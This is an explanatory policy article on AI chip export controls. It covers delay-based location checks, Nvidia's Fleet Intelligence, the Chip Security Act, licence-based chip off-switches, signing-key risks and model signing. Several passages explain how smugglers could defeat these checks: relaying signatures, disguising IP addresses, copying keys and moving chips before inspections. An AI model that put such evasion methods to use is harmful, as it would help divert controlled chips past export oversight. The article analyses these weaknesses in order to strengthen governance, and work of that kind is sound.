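An export licence specifies a destination, but BIS has no routine way to check whether a chip stays there. In 2025 TechSpot reported that the bureau had no information on where exported AI chips were. Smugglers rely on this lack of tracking. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route, in which a shell company imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

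In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, listed recent American prosecutions. Prosecutors allege that defendants exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and diverted servers worth $510 million. In October 2026, Nvidia still described the known diversion as insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

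### Measuring distance with a signed reply

GPS is little help because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. Delay-based location verification instead uses the speed of light and needs "landmark servers", trusted computers at known places. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore.

1. The landmark server picks a long random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
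2. The chip signs the number with its private identity key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks it against the chip's certificate.
4. The server halves the round-trip time, because the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies it by the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond.

If the reply took 10 ms, then

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

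The chip is therefore somewhere within 1,000 km of Singapore. That circle includes parts of several countries, but no part of mainland China or its large southern island, Hainan. A reply from Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, would need about 20 ms, and one from Shenzhen about 26 ms. The test therefore shows that the chip isn't in China, which is what export officials most want to know, though it can't confirm that the chip is in Johor. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 4 ms, that would narrow the chip's location to within 400 km of that city.

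An owner in Shenzhen could try to cheat by having a computer in Johor reply for the chip. That computer lacks the chip's private key, so it has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The owner can't prepare signatures in advance because nobody knows the number until the server sends it. Extra delay only makes the chip look farther away, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If four replies take 31, 12, 18 and 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server, and slow traffic probably explains the longer times.

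These distance estimates can be wrong in several ways. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious official would take a 10 ms reply to mean the chip could be up to 1,500 km away. Signing also takes time, and a chip that needs 4 ms to sign looks up to 400 km farther away than it is. The server could subtract those 4 ms, but then an owner who got the chip to sign in 1 ms would make it look 300 km nearer. Errors of this size hardly matter in Singapore but matter a great deal in Hanoi, which is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to rule China out.

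Someone who extracted a chip's private key could also copy it to an ordinary computer in Johor, and the test would then locate that computer instead of the chip. The server must also be where its operator says it is. If the operator secretly moved the "Singapore" landmark to Shenzhen, smuggled chips there would pass.

A slow or missing reply proves little. The chip may be in China, but it may also be switched off or behind a congested connection, so someone has to investigate.

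Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, using servers rented from Google. This is weaker evidence that it would work against determined owners of hundreds of thousands of chips. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million for the firmware update. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million about every 15 minutes.

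### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a different kind of tracker called Fleet Intelligence, a free service introduced in December 2025 for monitoring large numbers of data-centre GPUs. Nvidia built it mainly to help operators find overheating, faulty or idle chips.

An operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website and uses it to connect the agent, and the machine appears on a dashboard within about five minutes. The agent reads temperatures, power use, utilisation, memory errors, network links and software versions. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it doesn't change the server's settings, and publishes its source code so customers can check. The data go to an Nvidia cloud service, which keeps them for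 365 days unless the operator chooses another period.

Fleet Intelligence also checks, daily or on demand, whether each GPU is genuine. The agent collects a signed attestation report from the chip, and Nvidia's server checks it and returns a pass or a fail. This check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips, including the H100s and H200s in the $160 million smuggling allegations, can send telemetry but can't be checked this way, even though they can attest through other Nvidia software.

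The evidence for a chip's location is weaker than the evidence for its identity. In the user guide, operators themselves assign machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and the guide describes no timing test. Parameter, a stock-news site that is not a strong source on engineering, reported that the software turns network data into map coordinates and displays IP addresses. An IP address usually reveals the country, but an owner can disguise it by routing traffic through a computer elsewhere. A chip in Shenzhen could then pass the identity check while its traffic appeared to come from Singapore. Nvidia may use other, undisclosed checks, and it has most of what it would need to add a timing test.

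### The November requirement

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was voluntary until 30 November 2026, when the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees (The Korea Times, *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, 2026). Nvidia said the tool would let export officials audit the location and identity of chips. The company also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

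Nvidia said more than 100,000 GPUs are already covered, but it is unclear how many companies must comply. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the rule applies to "some" overseas providers, while Martin mentions no such limit. Press coverage gives no start date or penalty for refusing. It also doesn't explain whether the rule covers chips that providers already own, how Nvidia will treat Hopper chips that can't pass the identity check, or whether officials will see the live data or only what Nvidia chooses to send them. Nvidia's most obvious sanction would be to stop selling to a provider that refuses, which requires no new law.

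Even full compliance would leave gaps. If a provider bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 9,200, the other 800 could be in China or in storage as spares. Fleet Intelligence can't show which, because a chip without the agent sends no data, so Nvidia would have to compare the dashboard with sales records and send someone to look. A shell company that never rents out chips isn't a neocloud, so the rule may not apply to it.

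### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, one of the measures attached to the pending defence bill, would legally require every maker of advanced AI chips to carry out some form of checking. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, offered a full version on 28 June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The final wording may differ, although people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland of only minimal changes (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

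Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Four kinds would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip belongs;
- periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another company that Commerce considers reliable;
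- timed signals from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

So an inspector with a list of serial numbers could satisfy the Act, and no chip would have to report anything. The original Senate bill of May 2025, published by the U.S. Congress, was stricter and would have required location verification on the chips themselves within 180 days.

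Commerce would choose among these methods, and could set different ones for different regions and companies. It might accept a declaration from Microsoft for a data centre in Johor but require timed signals from a Malaysian competitor next door. The methods differ greatly in strength. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) notes that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by requiring inspections at short notice. Inspections may also cost more. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that timed signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

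If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible methods by mid-July 2027, propose rules by mid-September and issue final rules by 20 December 2027. It would also have to finish a study of stronger mechanisms by December 2028, and could impose them up to two years after completing the study. These are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner at every stage.

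The Act would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip abroad. Commerce could require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. It could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing export powers had not dealt adequately with foreign competition. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification.

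Companies would have limited protection against a bad decision. The June text carries over the exemption from ordinary administrative law that makes export licensing hard to challenge in court, although it requires public consultation on the rules. The confidentiality provisions that cover licence applications would also cover the record of chips, so the public would probably learn little from it.

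The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States. Unless manufacturers install the same mechanism in all their chips, a smuggler might buy servers in Texas that have none and ship them out under false papers.

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in May that an earlier version of the bill would cost private companies less than the threshold federal law sets for flagging expensive mandates.

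### Who gains power

None of this would let anyone switch off a chip. According to 3DTested, Nvidia stressed when it launched Fleet Intelligence that the tool only observes and can't act as a kill switch. If a GPU turned up in China, Nvidia would learn of it, but the GPU would keep running. A failed check has consequences only if someone decides to investigate, withhold further chips or prosecute. That makes tracking slower than an operating licence and much easier to contest, since the owner can keep using the chip in the meantime.

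Contesting a failed check could still be difficult. Suppose Nvidia's server wrongly fails 1,000 Blackwell chips in Johor. Nvidia also issued the chips' identity keys, supplied the reference values and holds the results. An independent check is hard to get, because even Intel's paid verification service forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's server when it checks processors and GPUs together. The provider's best defence would be to invite an inspector to count the chips. This is a good reason to keep physical inspections available even if timed signals work well.

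Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. Its records could show that chips it sold ended up in China, and it loses money if officials respond by restricting such sales. An error in its favour might be harder to spot than a false alarm, because no customer would complain about it. Nvidia can also see through Fleet Intelligence how busy each customer's chips are, which is useful when negotiating the next order.

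A delay test could spread this power more widely, because several organisations could run landmarks and compare results. A single dishonest operator could then not clear a smuggled chip unnoticed. The organisations would still rely on Nvidia's certificates to know which chip had answered. The June text does not require more than one operator.

Commerce would mainly gain information. It already claims authority over chips that foreign data centres rent to Chinese companies, but it has to find those data centres first. A record of every covered chip and its user would make that much easier. The record could also help Commerce decide which country's supplies to restrict in a dispute unrelated to smuggling.

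Whether tracking leads to switching chips off depends partly on the wording of the Act. The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, "geofencing" (limiting where a chip will work) or physical changes to hardware for location checks, which is weaker than banning them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* read an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June text also leaves Commerce's other export powers untouched, so a future administration might argue that it can use those powers to require these features.

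Some supporters want to go further than tracking. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters of plans for a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, covers only tracking. He plans to propose the licensing part next year.

### Security, feasibility and foreign buyers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that a flaw in the tracking mechanism proposed in an earlier Senate bill could reveal the location of chips in government and military systems, or let attackers disable them. The June text exempts chips in the United States and requires Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. These provisions only partly address the concern, because a manufacturer may well put the same firmware in every chip it sells, including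 exempt ones.

Supporters reply that chips already send out plenty of data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that adding location to the existing temperature and power readings would take little technical work. That is a fair reply to operators who already use Fleet Intelligence, but a weaker one to those who have refused to install it. A delay test is also more private than Fleet Intelligence, because it gives a rough distance without exposing the data on the chip, while Fleet Intelligence records how hard the chip is working. Privacy is therefore a stronger objection to Nvidia's current tool than to the delay test, which the Act mentions by name.

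The industry's argument that tracking may be infeasible has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has since said Nvidia's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The November requirement is stronger evidence, since Nvidia probably wouldn't require its customers to use a tool it thought couldn't work. But the requirement doesn't prove that timed signals would work at full scale. Trade associations want that proof before any mandate, and the Action Fund objects that nobody can provide it without deploying the system.

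Foreign buyers may dislike chips that report to an American company or government, as a former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 Congress put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The article warns that the same could happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But Chinese customers had limited access to Nvidia's chips in that period for other reasons, so the figure doesn't show how a buyer in Malaysia would react to tracking. The satellite rules also restricted the sales themselves, which is a heavier burden than a location check.

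Tracking could make some sales easier. The June text asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules had added compliance work for honest customers. He said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help get those customers' orders approved.

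## Operating licences: chips that stop without a fresh signature

An operating licence is a digital permission that expires, and an AI chip without a current one would do nothing or run slowly. Such licences exist only as designs for AI chips. The most similar commercial product is Intel On Demand, but a customer who buys no licence under that scheme still has a working processor.

People are interested in these designs mainly because of smuggling. Nvidia's tracking tool may reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, but it can't shut the chip down. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers are getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). If those chips had needed a new licence every week, they would have stopped working soon after they disappeared, unless the smugglers could also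 deceive the licensing office.

### Licence, meter and throttle

A licensing system has three parts. The licence is a signed message that sets how much work a chip may do. The meter counts the work, and the throttle slows or halts the chip when the count reaches the limit.

The choice of meter determines whom the limit affects. O'Gara and colleagues list running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent between chips among the candidates. Large training runs spread their work over thousands of chips, so a cap on data sent between chips would heavily restrict them but barely affect a researcher with a single chip. A cap on running time would affect both alike. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power use, though it would need added logic to compare those counts with a licence.

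The throttle could cut one function, such as memory transfers, or all of them. Secure boot already works as an extreme throttle.

### A design for existing chips

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out the simplest version that chips already on sale might be able to run. It would arrive as a firmware update, and its meter would count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use that up in

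10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

The process would go as follows:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own device number, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the licence number, so that the same licence won't work twice, and adds the allowance to the meter.
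4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection for any of this. The owner could apply by email, receive a batch of licences and carry them into an isolated data centre on a storage device.

On existing chips, the permanent record in step 3 would probably use spare fuses, tiny switches that work only once, so the number of fuses would limit the number of licences. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds left. If a chip has 100 and each licence uses one, licences must last an average of 1,826 ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days to cover five years, which rules out daily licences on that chip. As a fallback, the chip could keep no record and ask for permission with a fresh random number each time it starts.

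Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, but noted that this depended on unpublished details of the chips. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, which was probably more complicated because it required distinguishing one kind of work from another. But the firmware design relies on security features that a determined owner with physical access to the chip might get around.

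### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's second design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds the licence check into the silicon. Each of the chip's thousands of security blocks performs a small but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while it has an allowance.

When the power comes on, every block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing office. If the office approves, it signs the number and sends back the signature as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and tops up its allowance. Each operation then uses one unit, and the block stops working when its allowance reaches zero.

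The toy key from the opening section shows why the number has to be fresh. The public key was 33 and 3, and the private key was 7. Suppose a block generates the number 14. The office raises 14 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 20, as the licence. The block raises 20 to the power 3, which gives 8,000, and divides by 33. The remainder is 14, which matches its number, so it accepts the licence. Next time the block generates 5. If the owner resends the old licence, the check gives 14 instead of 5, and the block stays locked.

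Real blocks would use 128-bit random numbers and a different signature system, ECDSA. Petrie imagines a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That comes to 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (The paper's own total is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, but the chance is negligible either way.)

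The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of a block, with about 9,000 logic gates (some 36,000 transistors). The random number generator can need as few as 70 gates. Even 10,000 blocks would fill only half a percent of an H100, so engineering is a bigger concern than space. The blocks complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

The design is meant to withstand a secret project with a billion dollars trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Unlocking a handful in a laboratory would matter little, because training a leading AI model takes far more chips.

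In both of Petrie's designs, the chip stops working if it doesn't receive a new licence. A smuggler could block an "off" message by unplugging the chip from the internet or shielding it from radio signals, but blocking messages to a licensed chip only makes its licence run out sooner. The drawback is that every honest owner depends on a steady supply of new licences, whereas an "off" message would let them ignore licensing until somebody accused them of something.

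CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure enough module for AI chips. Chips sold before then would keep working without licences, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, so a large part of the world's computing power would at first be outside the system. But *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, the older chips' share of the total would fall to half after ten months and an eighth after thirty.

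### The key holder decides

The chip checks only the signature on a licence, not whether the holder deserves it under the government's rules. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, decide whether it may run. Each person contributes tokens for or against. To favour broad support over wealth, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total. If five supporters give 4 tokens each and one opponent gives 36, the supporters score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the opponent scores 6² = 36, so the supporters win with 20 tokens against 36. If the margin, here 64, meets the required minimum, the agent gets a licence with a computing budget and an expiry date.

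But somebody has to sign that licence, and the key holder can override a result they dislike, either by refusing to sign, which stops the agent, or by signing anyway, which lets it run. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that whoever holds the key "is the governance authority".

Proposals differ on who should approve licences. Petrie argued against chip makers, because turning customers away brings bad publicity, which gives a company a reason to approve everybody. Under Petrie's plan, a regulator would decide, and the maker's servers might deliver the licences. CNAS would accept either a manufacturer or a regulator. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want licences to help enforce a worldwide halt to the largest training runs, which would presumably need an international key holder. The same hardware could serve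 all three plans. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves the choice of who approves licences out of scope, and O'Gara and colleagues call it primarily a policy question.

The hardware design affects who has final control over licensing. In the firmware design, the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the chip maker signs. The maker could replace the key in an update, so the regulator would keep its power only as long as the maker cooperated or a court forced it to. In the embedded design, nobody can change the key after manufacture. The chip designer has to choose the authority before production starts, and owners are stuck with that choice even if the authority's management later gets worse.

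The embedded design also needs many more signatures than the firmware design. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licences a day per block, would require two billion signatures daily, or about 23,000 per second. Officials could decide which chips go on an approved list, but computers would have to do the signing and would need constant access to the key. The firmware design needs only one licence per chip. With weekly renewal, a million chips would require fewer than two signatures per second, and the key would be easier to guard.

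### Theft, destruction and a broken connection

The hypothetical country from the opening section has 90,000 AI chips. Suppose they run continuously, each chip gets a new licence only when its old one expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly. The table compares one-day and 30-day licences under these assumptions.

| Event | One-day licences | 30-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day network outage | All 90,000 chips stop; the country loses 135,000 chip-days of work | 6,000 chips stop; the country loses 6,000 chip-days |
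| Destruction of every copy of the key | All chips stop within a day | 3,000 chips stop each day, the last after 30 days |
| A thief copies the key | No chip stops, and the thief can license any chip | The same |
| The office stops using the stolen key | Honest owners' chips all stop within a day | Honest owners' chips all stop within 30 days |

In the two-day outage, chips with one-day licences are idle for a day and a half on average. With 30-day licences, only the chips whose licences expire during the outage stop, and they are idle for one day on average. If owners always renewed with half the allowance left, the 30-day chips would run throughout the outage, but the first one-day chips would still stop after 12 hours. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

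A power cut at the same time would be much worse. In the embedded design, a restarted chip has no allowance, so it needs a new licence even if the old one had 29 days left. The firmware design also loses the unused part of a licence at shutdown, but it lets the owner keep spares. A regulator wouldn't want an owner to keep many, because ten spare 30-day licences would let the owner keep running for 300 days after a refusal. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before it gets more.

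If a fire or a saboteur destroyed every copy of the signing key, nobody could issue another valid licence. With the firmware design, the chip maker could rescue the chips by releasing an update that contains a new public key. A thirty-day licence might leave enough time to test and install the update, but a one-day licence almost certainly wouldn't. If the public key were wired into the silicon, the chips could not be rescued, and longer licences would only postpone the loss. At $30,000 per chip, the country would lose $2.7 billion worth of chips.

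If a thief copies the signing key, the office can no longer stop a chip by refusing to sign its licence. The thief can keep signing new licences, so anyone they supply can run chips indefinitely, however short the office's own licences are. The thief can't switch chips off, because the office still has its copy of the key and goes on signing. Forged licences are identical in form to real ones, so the office might learn of the theft only when a chip it had cut off was found still working.

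Retiring a stolen key, the usual remedy, would leave honest owners unable to renew their licences, because the chips accept no other key. The thief's customers could keep running their chips on licences signed with the stolen key. With the firmware design, the maker could move honest owners to a new key, and 30-day licences would give it time to do so, but the owner of a smuggled chip would have no reason to install the update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests a different key for each batch of chips. If a million chips were split among ten keys, a thief who stole one key could license 100,000 chips.

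Keeping extra copies of a key protects against its destruction but makes theft easier. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year and a 0.1% chance of being stolen. With three copies in separate places, the chance of losing all of them falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, but the chance that somebody steals one roughly triples, to 0.3%. Requiring a quorum of holders to sign together would ease this conflict.

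### When nobody can replace the algorithm

Wiring a signature system into silicon protects it from tampering, but also means it can't be fixed later. If the signature algorithm, ECDSA, turned out to be weak, people could forge licences without stealing a signing key. Giving each batch of chips its own key wouldn't help, because every batch would use the same algorithm.

The designer therefore has to predict which algorithms will last. If work began now and took two to four years, and the chips then ran for five years, the algorithm would have to stay secure until some time between 2033 and 2035.

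It has become harder to predict how long an RSA key will stay secure. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. Two people working with AI coding agents then raised it to 862 and 896 bits within 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Nvidia's RSA keys are far longer, but a chip whose designer had hardwired a 1,024-bit key to save space would now be at risk. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that such keys are vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre GPUs.

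A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both RSA and ECDSA, even though ECDSA doesn't depend on factoring. The natural replacement is ML-DSA, an American standard designed to resist quantum computers. Its security relies on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its Claude models, that solves certain structured-lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve. The panel still advised moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

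That is reassuring enough for a laptop, which can get a software update if the assessment changes, but less so for a chip that has to use the same circuit until 2035. Staying with ECDSA isn't clearly safer. In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to new systems because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

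*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use ECDSA, some would use a quantum-resistant system, some would share a secret key with the licensing office, and some would check a long list of secret bits without any cryptography. If one method failed, the remaining blocks would keep an unlicensed chip locked. However, the office would have to run several licensing systems, and a failure in any of them could stop an honest owner's chip. The office would also have to store the shared secrets, which a thief could copy onto a memory stick. A thousand secret-key blocks on each of a million chips would require a billion keys of 32 bytes, or 32 gigabytes in total.

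### China's suspicions about the H20

The idea of remote shutdown caused a diplomatic dispute before anyone had built such a mechanism. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, the chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier.

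Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control, CTV News reported. Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities still sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

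The regulator's statement included no technical evidence, and the regulator may have confused a proposal with a product. CNAS had written in 2024 that chips from Nvidia and other firms already contained much of what on-chip controls would need, and Petrie had named the H100 as a candidate for the firmware design. Both were referring to components such as secure boot and protected memory. A chip with those components could run a licensing program if somebody wrote one, but that doesn't mean the H20 had one. Beijing also had a commercial reason to be suspicious, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

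Even so, Chinese customers had some reason to worry about the future. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its GPUs, and Petrie had described how a firmware update might add a licence requirement. Nvidia could truthfully say that its chips had no shutdown feature, but it could not promise that the US government would never order one. Customers could refuse the update, but Petrie's paper also listed ways to press them to accept it, such as making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases.

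### Nvidia's objections and the designers' replies

Nvidia set out its wider case in a blog post the following week. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post, which the company published in English and Chinese. Besides the argument about single points of failure, Nvidia listed critical uses of its GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme of the 1990s for government access to encrypted messages. It considered phone features such as remote wipe acceptable because they are optional and the owner controls them.

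Much of the post criticises secret controls, which the designers don't propose. CNAS had already argued that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. An operating licence would be public knowledge, and the owner would take part in every renewal. This answers the secrecy objection well, but not the parking-brake objection, because a driver who knows about the dealer's remote control still can't remove it.

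The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also has no "off" command for a hacker to steal. Each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted and responds only to a valid signature on its own random number, so an intruder would have to attack the licensing office or its connection to the chips. Nvidia is still right that this creates a valuable target, because an attack that blocked the office's signatures for longer than the licences last would stop every chip that depends on them. The random numbers also raise a privacy problem. A thousand blocks sending 16 bytes each produce 16,000 bytes per renewal, and the owner can't tell by looking at them whether they contain hidden data. The paper concedes that this may worry data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

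CNAS proposes applying the controls mainly to specialised data-centre chips, so the GPU inside a CT scanner would probably need no licence. But hospitals that send their scans to a data centre for analysis would depend on the cloud company's licences, even though they hadn't applied for one themselves.

Slowing a chip instead of stopping it might reduce the damage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes a full shutdown as the bluntest option, partly because it interrupts unrelated work on the same system, and proposes hardware that can slow AI work by degrees. Chandra and colleagues want any halt to be a pause followed by a review with due process. Slowing a chip would give its owner time to object while some work continued. It would help less with systems like radar, which may be useless if their results arrive late.

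Both sides want more testing. Petrie called for auditors and friendly attackers from outside the chip companies, since a manufacturer might prefer a cheap mechanism that causes its customers little trouble. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips and introducing the controls gradually, starting where attacks are less likely. It also accepted that commercial security features aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Nvidia would probably agree, but it concludes that the controls shouldn't be built.

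## Model signatures: proof of origin and permission to run

An operating licence controls whether a chip runs, and a signature on an AI model could control which models it runs. Today's model signatures only let users check that the files they downloaded are the ones the publisher released. Anyone can ignore such a provenance signature and run the model anyway. An approval signature would come from an authority, and a chip would not run a model without it. Both kinds of signature use the same mathematics, but they differ in who chooses the key that the check accepts and what happens when the check fails.

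### Signing a folder of files

A large model usually comes as a folder containing the weights (often split over many files), a configuration file that describes the model's layout, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signing the whole folder at once. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer led its development at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025.

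Signing and checking take four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file. It can cut very large files into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It lists every file name with its hash in a document called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a small separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the list.

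The toy recipe from the opening section, which adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, shows how this works. Suppose the weights have the fingerprint 8, the configuration 5 and the tokenizer 12. The manifest lists all three, and its own fingerprint is 8 + 5 + 12 = 25. The publisher raises 25 to the power of the private key, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the signature. To check it, a user raises 31 to the power of the public key, 3, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 25. If an attacker swaps in a tokenizer with the fingerprint 13, that number doesn't match the 12 in the manifest. If the attacker also changes the 12 to 13, the manifest's fingerprint becomes 26, which doesn't match the 25 recovered from the signature.

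*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one manifest that covers all of a model's files. If publishers signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an outdated tokenizer, and both signatures would still be valid. The paper also recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication, and checking the signature just before the model is loaded into memory.

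Checking late is slow for big models. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. An intruder could also change the data after the processor has checked it and before the GPU receives it. The two Intel researchers propose hashing the model on the GPU instead. Their software does this on current hardware, but proving that nobody tampered with the check will require newer processors.

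### Whom the user has to trust

According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, OMS lets a publisher choose whether to sign with a bare key, a certificate or an identity from Sigstore, an open-source signing service.

With a bare key, the user gets the publisher's public key, perhaps from the publisher's website, and keeps it. No other organisation is involved. But if the website was fake, the key is fake too, and if a thief copies the private key, users have no way to find out until the publisher warns them.

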